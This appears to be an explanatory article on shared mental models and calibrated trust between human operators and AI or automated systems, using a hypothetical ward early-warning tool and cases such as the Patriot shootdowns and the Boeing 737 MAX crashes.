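# Shared mental models and appropriate trust between operators and AI systems in high-stakes work

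## What are a shared mental model and appropriate trust?

A shared mental model is the compatible understanding that members of a team have of their task, their equipment, each other and how they work together. Appropriate trust is trust that matches what a system can do, both overall and in the case at hand. Both ideas come from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, and long predate the AI systems to which researchers now apply them. They both apply to operators, the people who work with an automated or AI system and are responsible for the outcome, such as pilots using an autopilot, engineers in a control room or nurses on a ward. Operators must repeatedly decide whether to rely on the system, and it is hard to decide well without some idea of what the system is doing and where it tends to fail.

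A hypothetical nurse on a night shift has five patients and an AI early-warning tool. The tool uses each patient's electronic record to calculate the risk that the patient will need intensive care within twelve hours, and it sounds an alert when the risk passes a threshold. The nurse can then go to the bedside, call a doctor or carry on with the medication round. When there is no alert, the nurse still has to decide how much to rely on its absence.

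### Mental models

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Human factors researchers later applied the idea to how people understand machines. For them, a mental model lets a person describe what a system is for, explain what it is doing now and predict what it will do next. The nurse's model of the early-warning tool might be only "it checks pulse, blood pressure and breathing, and goes off when they get bad".

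In a chapter of the 1983 collection *Mental Models*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman observed that people's mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people have little ability to "run" them in their heads. The models need not be technically accurate, but they must be functional, and people keep adjusting them through use until they get a workable result. The drawback is that a nurse whose crude model has worked for a year has no particular reason to improve it.

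Norman's *Cognitive Engineering* (1986) traces errors in a user's mental model to the way the user has to form it, an explanation designers still learn. The designer has a conceptual model of the system and builds the system to fit it. The user normally never meets the designer, and so has to build a mental model from the system image, which is everything the system presents: its screen, controls, manual and behaviour in use. SIUE's *Conceptual Model*, a university teaching slide, gives the designer's goal as a match between the conceptual model and the user's mental model of the task.

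On the ward, the nurse's and the designers' mental models of the tool can differ even when everything on the screen is accurate. The designers know that the tool computes its score from whatever staff last entered in the record. The nurse sees the score refresh every few minutes and reasonably concludes that the tool is monitoring the patient continuously. But if a colleague last recorded vital signs at midnight, a reassuring score at four in the morning reflects the patient's condition four hours earlier.

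Landay (2013), in *Conceptual Models*, a lecture for interface designers, lists slow performance, errors and frustration as the results of such a mismatch. Landay also gives two possible repairs: make the controls fit the customer's model, or make them fit the actual system. For the early-warning tool, the designers could connect it to a continuous monitor, so that the nurse's belief becomes true. Or they could print the age of the readings next to the score, so that the nurse stops believing it. The second is far cheaper. (With a trained AI the designer's own model also has gaps, since nobody wrote down the rules by which it arrives at a score.)

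### Shared mental models

The team version of the idea began with an observation about experts. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, psychologists who worked on training for the US Navy, noticed that very good teams could often coordinate with hardly a word. They proposed that the members held compatible models of the work and could therefore predict one another. In 1993, with Sharolyn Converse, they set out what such models contain. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, summarise the four contents, which on the ward would look roughly like this:

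- The equipment: what the early-warning tool, the monitors and the record system do, and how they break down.
- The task: how patients deteriorate, which procedures apply, and what limits the staff work under.
- The team members: who is skilled at what, and who is weak at what. The night doctor may be new, and the tool may be poor with patients who have had recent surgery.
- The team interaction: who does what and who depends on whom, for example who responds to an alert and who tells the doctor.

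Team members do not need identical knowledge to have a shared mental model. In *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness* (1996), Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas gave the example of a two-seat fighter aircraft. The pilot probably does not need to know in detail how the radar works, because the flight officer in the other seat runs it. But the pilot does need to know when the radar scope lacks crucial flight information, so as to supply it. Both must know what each needs from the other, and at what point in the task. Stout and her co-authors offered this as informed speculation, and said that without experiments it was hard to specify which parts of the knowledge a team must share.

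The same applies on the ward. The nurse does not need to understand the tool's mathematics. But when the nurse sees that a patient has turned grey and confused, the tool cannot use that observation until somebody enters it in the record. A nurse who knows this will enter it or give the score less weight.

Compatibility is also more useful than sameness because two people can agree perfectly and both be wrong. If the nurse and the doctor both take a low score to mean that somebody has recently checked the patient, their models are identical but the patient is no safer. Researchers therefore measure the similarity of team members' models separately from their accuracy, which they usually judge by comparison with an expert's model. A further question is whether software can hold a model in the sense that the pilot and the flight officer do. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*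 (2022), a theoretical review, left open how the concept changes when one member of the team is an AI.

### The evidence from human teams

The idea owes much of its standing to a laboratory experiment reported in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues, 2000). In the experiment, 56 pairs of undergraduates flew a series of missions in a flight-combat simulation on a personal computer. Each student separately filled in two grids comparing pairs of concepts, one about the task and one about the team. A network algorithm then computed how far the two partners' grids converged. Pairs with more convergent models, of either the task or the team, went on to work together better and perform better. Teamwork quality fully mediated the effect on performance, meaning that convergence had no separate link to performance once the researchers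 accounted for how well a pair worked together. This fits the theory, which predicts that a shared model affects performance by changing how the crew coordinates.

Students using a desktop simulator differ from crews in a cockpit, so the pooled evidence is more informative. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 231 correlations from 65 independent studies, with 3,738 teams and about 18,000 people. It covered "team cognition" generally, which includes both shared mental models and transactive memory, in which members know different things and know who knows what. After a correction for measurement error, team cognition correlated with team performance at .38, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. The correlation was .31 for objective measures of performance, such as simulation scores, and .44 for ratings by supervisors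 or the teams themselves. Some of that difference may come from raters who noticed signs of a common understanding and rated the team higher for it, so the lower figure seems safer to rely on.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also asked whether team cognition helps explain performance beyond other good qualities of a team. Cohesion and teamwork behaviour together explained 11.6% of the variance in performance, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. So shared understanding makes its own contribution, though most of the difference in performance between teams comes from other factors.

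A less convenient result concerns the kind of team. The authors had expected similar and accurate models to matter most in action teams, the surgical and military sort that must coordinate physical actions against the clock. For the quality of teamwork they did matter more there than in teams that mainly make decisions (.33 against .15). For performance the order was the other way round:

| Type of team | Similar or accurate models and performance | Complementary knowledge and performance |
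|---|---|---|
| Action teams | .25 | .47 |
| Project teams | .52 | .54 |
| Decision-making teams | .40 | .30 |
| All teams | .32 | .44 |

So in the teams most like those in high-stakes work, knowing who knows what predicted performance better than having similar mental models, which fits the fighter crew. But it would be unwise to rely heavily on this result. In *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) repeated the analysis on a larger set of studies. They still found the overall association, but across teams, similar and accurate models now had the stronger link to performance, while complementary knowledge kept the stronger link to teamwork.

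These findings are mostly correlations, and the influence probably runs both ways, since teams that work well together also come to understand one another. A later meta-analysis, *Conditioning team cognition* (2021), concluded that team cognition matters most when the team's composition, leadership, structure or technology offers few substitutes for it. For example, a ward with an excellent charge nurse and a strict escalation protocol may function adequately even if its staff have rather poor mental models.

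### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

Most human factors work now uses the definition of trust that the engineers John Lee and Katrina See gave in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system or handing it the job. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Inferring trust from behaviour alone can therefore lead to mistakes. The nurse may trust the tool and still miss an alert because two other patients need attention, or distrust it and go to the bedside anyway because hospital policy demands it.

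Other researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to action than an attitude is. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, reconciles the two definitions by treating this willingness as an intention that results when a person weighs their attitude against the perceived risk. A nurse with the same opinion of the tool in both cases might accept a low score for a robust thirty-year-old but double-check it for a frail ninety-year-old.

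According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for the operator to understand completely. Problems arise when that trust doesn't match what the system can do. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the resulting failures misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, or relying on a system when it is wrong. Disuse is neglecting or rejecting a system that would have been right. They use a third term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who remain. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

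False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace them to a neglect of base rates, meaning how often the dangerous condition occurs. When the condition is rare, even a tool that looks accurate can give mostly false alarms. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patient-nights on the ward end in serious deterioration, and that the tool catches 80% of these and gives a false alarm on 10% of the rest. It will give 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, so about six in seven are false. A nurse who works with the tool for some months will notice this and may start to ignore its alerts.

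Yet ignoring it would be a mistake. A patient with an alert is still about seven times as likely to deteriorate as a patient picked at random, and a walk to the bedside costs little. Appropriate trust here means going to look every time without assuming that the patient is in danger. It also means knowing something about the 4 patients in 1,000 for whom the tool stays silent when it should not. If those are mostly patients whose vital signs staff seldom record, the nurse can take silence as good evidence in general and as poor evidence for them. The line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong is its error boundary, and a usable picture of that boundary is the part of a mental model on which appropriate trust most depends. Researchers at the 2026 meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society start from the same point: *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) ties the performance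 of human-AI teams to the AI's accuracy and also to the person's ability to detect errors and understand how the system behaves. (Lee and See divide the match between trust and capability into finer dimensions, which bear on how it goes wrong.)

### Situation awareness and transparency

A mental model is the standing knowledge the nurse brings to work every night, while situation awareness is the nurse's grasp of what is happening tonight. The usual definition of situation awareness, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state in the near future. The nurse perceives that the patient in bed four is breathing faster than at midnight, understands this as a possible sign of infection, and expects the blood pressure to fall within hours. The nurse uses the mental model to understand and project,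 so a poor model will damage situation awareness even when every reading is visible.

The situation an operator must understand includes the state of the system itself. Stout and colleagues give the example of Eastern Airlines Flight 401, which crashed into the Florida Everglades in December 1972. The crew were absorbed in a faulty landing gear indicator light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. They also cite an analysis of 175 military aircraft mishaps that investigators had attributed to human error, which found that problems with situation awareness caused most of them.

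Transparency is the practice of showing the operator a system's goals, reasoning, limits and expected results during the work. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, it can still affect the decision being made. If the screen shows at four in the morning that the score uses midnight readings, the nurse can take new ones. If an analyst works out at a review the following week which inputs kept the score low, the nurse may gain a better model for next time, but it is too late to change the decision about that patient. A reviewer can also study an explanation for an hour, whereas a nurse has to read a display while attending to everything else. A related term, legibility, is how easily an observer can infer a system's intentions from what it does or shows. For example, a delivery robot without a display is legible if it turns early towards the door it is going to use.

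Transparency can change how trust relates to reliance. Lyons and colleagues report an experiment in which participants complied with a path-planning program twice as often when they could see why it proposed a new route for a drone. The earlier correlation between their trust and their compliance disappeared, probably because they judged the proposal by the reason for it and relied less on their general opinion of the program.

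### What makes work high-stakes

Work is high-stakes when poor performance can cause injury, death or large losses. Time pressure adds to the difficulty because it removes the chance to ask questions. Theorists cited in Lim and Klein's (2006) work on action teams argue that similar mental models help people anticipate each other when there is little opportunity for discussion. An operator working with an AI system is in much the same position. A nurse who receives an alert as a patient collapses has no time to investigate how the tool arrives at its scores, and has to act on an existing mental model of the tool.

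Rare failures make that model hard to correct. A nurse with five patients a night needs 200 shifts, about a year of full-time work, to see the 1,000 patient-nights in the calculation above. In that year the tool will miss four deteriorations. It is hard to learn an error boundary from four cases, even if the nurse recognises all of them as misses, and an operator in aviation or nuclear power may go a whole career without meeting the failure that matters. If people revise their models through use, as Norman held, operators will learn least from use alone about the failures that do the most harm.

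The operator is also accountable for the outcome, whether the AI's advice was good or bad, and so cannot treat the choice to follow it as somebody else's. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report on military uses of AI, notes that people are legally and morally responsible for their actions. It judges that human-AI teams will outperform people or AI systems alone only if people can understand and predict what the system does, develop appropriate trust in it, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time.

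## How does a wrong mental model lead to misplaced trust?

An operator can misplace trust by thinking too well or too badly of a system in general, or by judging it fairly overall but relying on it in the wrong cases. Mental models matter for both mistakes because operators seldom have statistics on a system's accuracy, so they mostly decide how far to trust it based on what they believe about it. If a belief is false, an operator can reason sensibly from it and still misplace their trust.

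### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds. Performance is what the system does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how the system works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether the operator is using it for that.

People also infer one kind of information from another, which is often how a wrong mental model starts. The nurse who trusted a stale score had seen how often it refreshed (performance) and reasonably inferred that the tool was monitoring the patient continuously (process). A mistake about purpose can do similar harm. The tool predicts only the next twelve hours, so a nurse who takes a low score as a sign that the patient can go home tomorrow is relying on it for something it does not predict, even if the score is correct.

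Lee and See also draw on research about trust between people, which suggests that trust is fairly stable when it has several bases and volatile when it has only one. This seems plausible for trust in machines too. An operator who knows only a system's track record has no way to tell whether its first serious failure reflects a problem with one kind of case or with all of them.

Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, and the evidence they review does not really support blaming misplaced trust on such people. In one 1993 experiment, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

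### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between how much a person trusts a system and how capable the system is. They call trust that exceeds the system's capability "overtrust", which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls below it "distrust", which can lead to disuse.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose the early-warning tool is right far more often about patients with hourly readings than about patients with readings every six hours. If a nurse trusts it almost equally for both, the nurse's trust has poor resolution.

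Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular part of the system or the particular moment. With high functional specificity, the nurse might trust the tool's alerts about breathing and doubt its alerts about infection. With high temporal specificity, the nurse would trust a score more just after a colleague has entered new readings than four hours later. Lee and See also include changes of context in temporal specificity, so trust should also fall when the system meets conditions it handles badly.

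An operator whose trust matches a tool's overall accuracy can still misjudge when to rely on it. For example, a nurse may correctly believe that a tool is right 90% of the time but be unable to tell from that figure whether it is right about a particular patient.

### The same amount of reliance, with different results

Suppose an AI is right in 98% of routine cases, which make up 80% of the work, and in 58% of unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. An operator working alone is right in 85% of cases of either kind. For each case, the operator can accept the AI's answer or decide without it.

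| When the operator relies on the AI | Share of cases left to the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 85% |
| Always | 100% | 90% |
| In routine cases only | 80% | 95.4% |
| In a random 80% of cases | 80% | 89% |
| In all unusual cases and three-quarters of routine ones | 80% | 87.4% |

The last three operators rely on the AI equally often, but over 1,000 cases they make 46, 110 and 126 mistakes. They differ only in what they know, or think they know, about the error boundary. The operator in the bottom row might believe that computers are most useful for difficult cases. That belief is reasonable but false for this AI, and it leads to more mistakes than choosing at random. A manager who recorded only how often each operator accepted the AI's advice could not tell the three apart.

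The operator's knowledge does not have to be perfect. If the operator takes over a share *d* of the unusual cases and a share *f* of the routine ones, the percentage of correct decisions is 90 + 5.4*d* − 10.4*f*. An operator who takes over every unusual case can also take over about half of the routine ones by mistake before doing worse than someone who always accepts the AI's answer. But this margin shrinks as failures become rarer, which is a problem for high-stakes work, where failures may well be rare. If only 5% of cases are unusual, the operator can take over only about 11% of the routine ones by mistake.

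The example is simplified. In it, all mistakes are equally serious, the operator's own judgement is no worse in unusual cases, and the unusual cases have something recognisable in common.

### Which error boundaries can people learn?

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested that last assumption. They expected three properties to affect how well people learn where an AI goes wrong. An error boundary is parsimonious if a short description captures it, such as "wrong about young patients with low blood pressure". It is stochastic if the description only partly separates the errors from the correct answers. The third property is the task's dimensionality, the number of features that describe each case.

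In the experiments, 25 paid online workers in each condition played a game. Objects of various shapes, sizes and colours came down an assembly line, and the worker had to say whether each was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. A worker who accepted it gained 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. The worker could instead press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. With these payoffs, accepting was worthwhile only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers had assigned the defects at random, so the workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves, only to recognise when Marvin was wrong.

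On average the workers did learn, but one of them, for whom Marvin was wrong about all small circles, learned unevenly. After a costly mistake, this worker stopped accepting Marvin's answers about small red circles, but then lost money several times on small blue ones. The worker learned to override those too, slipped once more on a small red circle, and only then began to treat all small circles alike. Bansal and colleagues call the worker's earlier mental model, which covered only small red circles, over-fitted because it was too narrow. The opposite error would be to distrust Marvin about every small shape.

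Simple boundaries were easier to learn. Workers earned more when one combination of features marked Marvin's errors (red and square) than when two did (red and square, or small and circular). Their scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose.

Randomness had a more serious effect. When Marvin was wrong on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and never wrong on the others, workers still improved, though more slowly as the errors became less regular. But when Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, the share of workers who chose the best action stayed close to 50% throughout.

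The payoffs may explain part of that failure. When Marvin is right about 85% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its answer earns an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. The worker gives up very little by pressing "compute" every time, so some of the apparent failure to learn could be sensible caution. Still, this condition is the most realistic, because a medical AI is likely to fail often on some kinds of patient and occasionally on any of them.

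In other respects the game was easier than real work. Workers found out immediately after each round whether they had decided well, and they could always choose a safe alternative with one click. Bansal and colleagues also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably removed some honest workers who never found the rule. The results are best read as showing which boundaries are easier to learn, not how quickly a nurse would learn them.

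Bansal and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the pattern of an AI's errors as well as their number. Between two models of similar accuracy, a developer should choose the one with more regular errors, and sometimes even a slightly less accurate model makes for a better team. They also name three sources of irregular errors. The developer may have kept the model so simple that it gets some cases wrong, the outcome may be partly random, or the model may use features that the person cannot see, so that two cases look identical to the person but the model is right about only one.

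*Navigating AI Errors* notes in 2026 that few studies have yet compared different patterns of AI errors. A related experiment, *From Use to Oversight*, tested whether it helps to understand how a system works. In it, 48 people read a description of either what an AI writing assistant did or how it worked, then used it to write a cover letter. The assistant occasionally made ungrammatical suggestions. People who had read how it worked understood it better, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. They also judged the assistant more usable, perhaps because the explanation made it seem more dependable than it was. The study was small and the task was low-stakes, but the results suggest that people can understand how a system works without having an accurate model of its errors.

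*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue et al., 2026) describes the wider evidence on human-AI teams as mixed and highly dependent on context. A team can do worse than either the person or the AI alone when people over-rely on the AI or the interaction is badly designed.

### When the person has information that the system lacks

When error boundaries are hard to learn, one alternative is to let software assign each case to the AI or the person. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. The software estimates how likely the person is to be right about a case, compares this with the AI's confidence in its own best answer, and assigns the case to whichever has the higher estimate.

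In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) analysed what software needs in order to choose well between a person and an AI. They use "calibration" in the statistical sense: a predictor is calibrated for a group of cases if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur in that group. A predictor that sorts cases into fine groups can be calibrated for each one, but with coarse groups it may be right only on average. They prove that the software makes the best possible choices if and only if its groups are fine enough to separate the cases where the person is better from those where the AI is better. The more expert the person, the finer the groups have to be. In the extreme, the software would have to capture so much of the person's knowledge that the person might no longer be needed.

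The requirement becomes impossible to meet when the person uses information that the software does not have. Suppose a group of patients have identical electronic records, and the AI is right about them 85% of the time. Half of them look visibly ill or visibly well, and the nurse's bedside judgement is right for 95% of these patients. For the other half, it is right 65% of the time. The software cannot distinguish the two halves, so it can only use the nurse's average of 80%. Because this is below 85%, it assigns all of these patients to the AI, and the team is right 85% of the time. Someone who could see both the record and the patient would assign the first half to the nurse and the rest to the AI, and the team would be right 90% of the time. More data of the same kind would not close this five-point gap, because the information that separates the two halves is not in the record.

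Nalisnick and colleagues find that the loss disappears only when the extra information never changes who should decide. They see no such barrier to combining the two predictions, because the person's answer then carries some of the hidden information. They tested this with images of skin lesions and simulated people who were given only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion. The combined prediction was best when the AI was best calibrated. When the simulated people used the same image as the AI, the combined accuracy was highest with the worst-calibrated AI, because the method counted the same evidence twice.

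The proof gives a reason to leave the choice with an operator who has information of their own, although it concerns software that assigns cases and does not show that people would assign them better. On the ward, the nurse can see both the score and the patient. To use that advantage, the nurse also needs a fair idea of where the tool fails, which workers in the assembly-line game found hard to learn.

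### Automation surprises and mode errors

In those experiments, an AI gave advice and a person accepted or rejected it. But much automation in high-stakes work acts without being asked. A wrong mental model then leads to automation surprises, in which the system does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator expected. In studies of airline crews in the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that even experienced pilots did not fully understand cockpit automation, particularly how it behaves in unusual situations.

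Many of these surprises involve modes. A mode is a setting that changes what a control or display means, and a mode error is an action that would be right in another mode but is wrong in the current one. French investigators considered a mode error a likely cause of the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people. The same knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. The crew probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast as that angle required.

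In Lee and See's terms, mode errors are failures of specificity. The crew may have been right to trust the autopilot in general, and the autopilot did exactly what its current mode required, but the crew lacked an accurate picture of which function was active.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the campaign, and the other nine were against real ballistic missiles.

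*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, by John Hawley of the US Army Research Laboratory (2007), reports that a series of operational tests had shown that the Patriot system sometimes misclassified the objects it tracked. The developers did not fully correct the fault in later software, and information about it did not reach the operators' training, tactics or standing procedures. The crews' mental model of the system therefore left out this type of error. The Army's air defence culture led them to keep believing that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles, which Hawley traces partly to the system's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

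This is close to a textbook failure of functional specificity. Patriot's reputation came from its use against ballistic missiles, but crews also trusted it to tell missiles from aircraft, which is a different function. The Tornado was the only object that US crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the campaign.

The context had also changed. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were some 41,000 friendly flights and nine ballistic missile engagements. With so many friendly flights, even very rare errors matter. If the system had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

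The board of inquiry's findings, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), give some reason to think the Tornado would have survived if the crew had known all this. The crew had about one minute to decide, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. They also believed that a missile was coming straight at them, and they followed the rules of engagement. Knowing about the misclassifications would have given them a reason to wait, but they might still have lacked the confidence to do so.

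The board also identified causes that had nothing to do with what the crew had learned about Patriot:

- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's electronic query with a friendly code, had a fault.
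- The battery had not loaded a second set of codes that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- Planners had routed returning aircraft without taking account of where the Patriot batteries were.

The Tornado's crew also had a wrong mental model, because they did not know that their identification system had failed. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, but the cockpit might not display certain power failures. Procedures existed for flying without the system, but the crew had no reason to use them.

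### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high relative to the airflow. On both flights, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

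The Lion Air pilots could neither trust nor distrust MCAS, because nobody had told them that it existed. AirInsight quotes an official finding that Boeing asked for and obtained the removal of references to MCAS from the crew manual hours after regulators approved a redesign of the software. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* adds that Boeing rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS. The pilots therefore had no information about the system's purpose or process, and could judge its performance only from its effects on the aircraft. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes Indonesia's investigators, who wrote that the malfunction led to interactions "which the flight crew did not understand or know how to resolve".

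According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, the pilots also did not know that the same aircraft had suffered the same fault on a flight the day before. The earlier crew did not report the fault after landing. They had stopped it by switching off the system that moves the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS adjusts, although they knew no more about MCAS than the crew who died the next day. Not knowing about MCAS therefore made the accident more likely, but not inevitable.

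The crash had many other causes. Boeing had designed MCAS to depend on a single sensor, which was 21 degrees out, and nobody detected the error before take-off. During the flight the pilots had to handle several alerts at once and a stream of messages from air traffic control. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists weaknesses in the crew's performance among the nine contributing factors, including manual flying and communication, which had already appeared in training. An investigator said at a news conference that the crash would not have happened if any one of the nine had been absent. The table of contents of KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report, has separate headings for the designers' assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise a failure and react to it. Boeing had followed official guidance in assuming three seconds,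 but the Lion Air pilots took longer, so the designers had a wrong mental model of the operators.

The Ethiopian crash is harder to attribute to a lack of information, because Boeing had told every operator of the 737 MAX about MCAS four months earlier, according to the US accident investigator, the NTSB. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators had ordered airlines to pass on written instructions for dealing with the fault but had not required formal training. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* says the Ethiopian report gave the probable cause as repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS. The NTSB, however, argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures.

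Two crashes are too few to determine how much the missing information contributed. But the second suggests that reading about a system is not enough to give a pilot a mental model that works within seconds, while alarms are sounding. It also shows that secrecy alone is not a full explanation. In the announcement of its findings, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the House committee blamed faulty technical assumptions and very weak government oversight as well as Boeing's lack of transparency.

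### Do these terms explain accidents?

Some researchers doubt that terms such as trust and complacency explain accidents at all. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made the best-known case in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), using complacency as their main example. They argued that such terms replace one label with another without breaking the problem down into anything measurable. If investigators infer that a crew was complacent because it missed a failure, and then say it missed the failure because it was complacent, they have explained nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel added that no evidence could refute such an explanation, and that people easily stretch it to situations it was never meant for.

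Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), citing a large body of experiments in which researchers measure situation awareness, workload and trust separately from performance, through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires. An operator can understand a situation perfectly and still fail, or perform well by luck. They also argued that the terms are useful because they suggest different remedies. Operators who do not understand the situation may need a better display, while operators with too much to do may need fewer tasks.

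The Patriot case gives some support to both sides. The general who commissioned Hawley's study worried about operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation", and Hawley attributes the shootdowns partly to "automation bias", defined as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. Taken alone, that term does little more than redescribe what happened. Patriot crews acted on the system's classification in all 11 engagements, and nobody attributes their decisions to bias in the nine where the system was right.

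By contrast, Hawley's claim about the test results identifies a particular fact that the operators did not know, the people who did know it, and the point at which it failed to reach training. Each of these can be checked and could have turned out to be false. Hawley's team had followed an approach to investigating human error from an earlier book by Dekker. "The crew had a wrong mental model" is open to the same objection as "the crew was complacent" unless the investigator can say which belief was wrong and has evidence for it other than the accident itself. For the Lion Air pilots, that evidence is the manual. The evidence from the assembly-line game is stronger because the researchers chose the error boundary themselves and could watch what happened when they changed it.

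## In what sense can a person and an AI system share a mental model?

In the Patriot and 737 MAX cases, the operators had wrong mental models of the machine. The 737 MAX also embodied a wrong model of its operators, because its designers had assumed that pilots would react within three seconds. When researchers say that a person and an AI system share a mental model, they may mean the operator's model of the AI, the AI's representation of the operator and the task, or the compatibility of the actions that follow from the two. Any one of these can exist without the others.

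The early-warning tool on the ward represents the patient's risk but not the nurse, yet the two can work well together. Suppose the tool repeats an alert every ten minutes until somebody acknowledges it. A nurse who knows this acknowledges the alert on the way to the bedside, so it stops once someone is responding. Now suppose the designers add a model of the nurse. The tool infers from the medication log that the nurse is busy with another patient, and holds back less urgent alerts until the round is over. It now represents the nurse fairly accurately, but their actions are less compatible, because a nurse who doesn't know about the change will take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

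### A definition that does not require a mind

The conceptual model in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* consists of a person, an AI, their task environment, and a researcher or designer. The person and the AI each have a mental model that depends on their prior knowledge, the task environment, the designer and the other teammate. If all goes well, the two mental models converge as the work proceeds, until they yield equivalent predictions about the task and about each other. The shared mental model consists of the parts of both models that yield those predictions.

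Because this definition depends on expectations, a nurse's memory of past shifts and a table of numbers in software can count as a shared model even though they have nothing else in common. The definition also gives designers unusual influence, since they build the AI and usually decide what its operators learn about it. If the designers don't know that the tool does badly with patients who have had recent surgery, neither its scores nor the nurse's training will reflect the problem, and the two models will agree but both be wrong.

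Nearly every AI has a task model in this sense, because something in it has to represent the work. An AI built for one task generally has no team model, meaning it makes no inferences about its users. At most it has fixed assumptions about them, like the three seconds. The reviewers point out that when an AI's behaviour is fixed, there is a correct set of expectations and the person has to adopt it. So for much of the automation in cockpits and control rooms, "sharing" a mental model mostly means that the operator's model is accurate.

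The reviewers concluded in 2022 that inconsistent terms and a lack of effective measures were holding the idea back. At that time, nobody had shown a quantitative link between any version of a human-AI shared mental model and better team performance, and no study had measured both the human and the AI members of a team. Some studies also mistook people's knowledge of the current situation for a measure of their mental models.

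Research on teams uses untidy vocabulary well beyond the term "shared mental model". *Team cognition at a crossroad* (2021) found ten disjointed constructs in research on team cognition, and called the field's own lack of shared cognition "surprising and ironic". *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) lists ten overlapping concepts for people working with machines.

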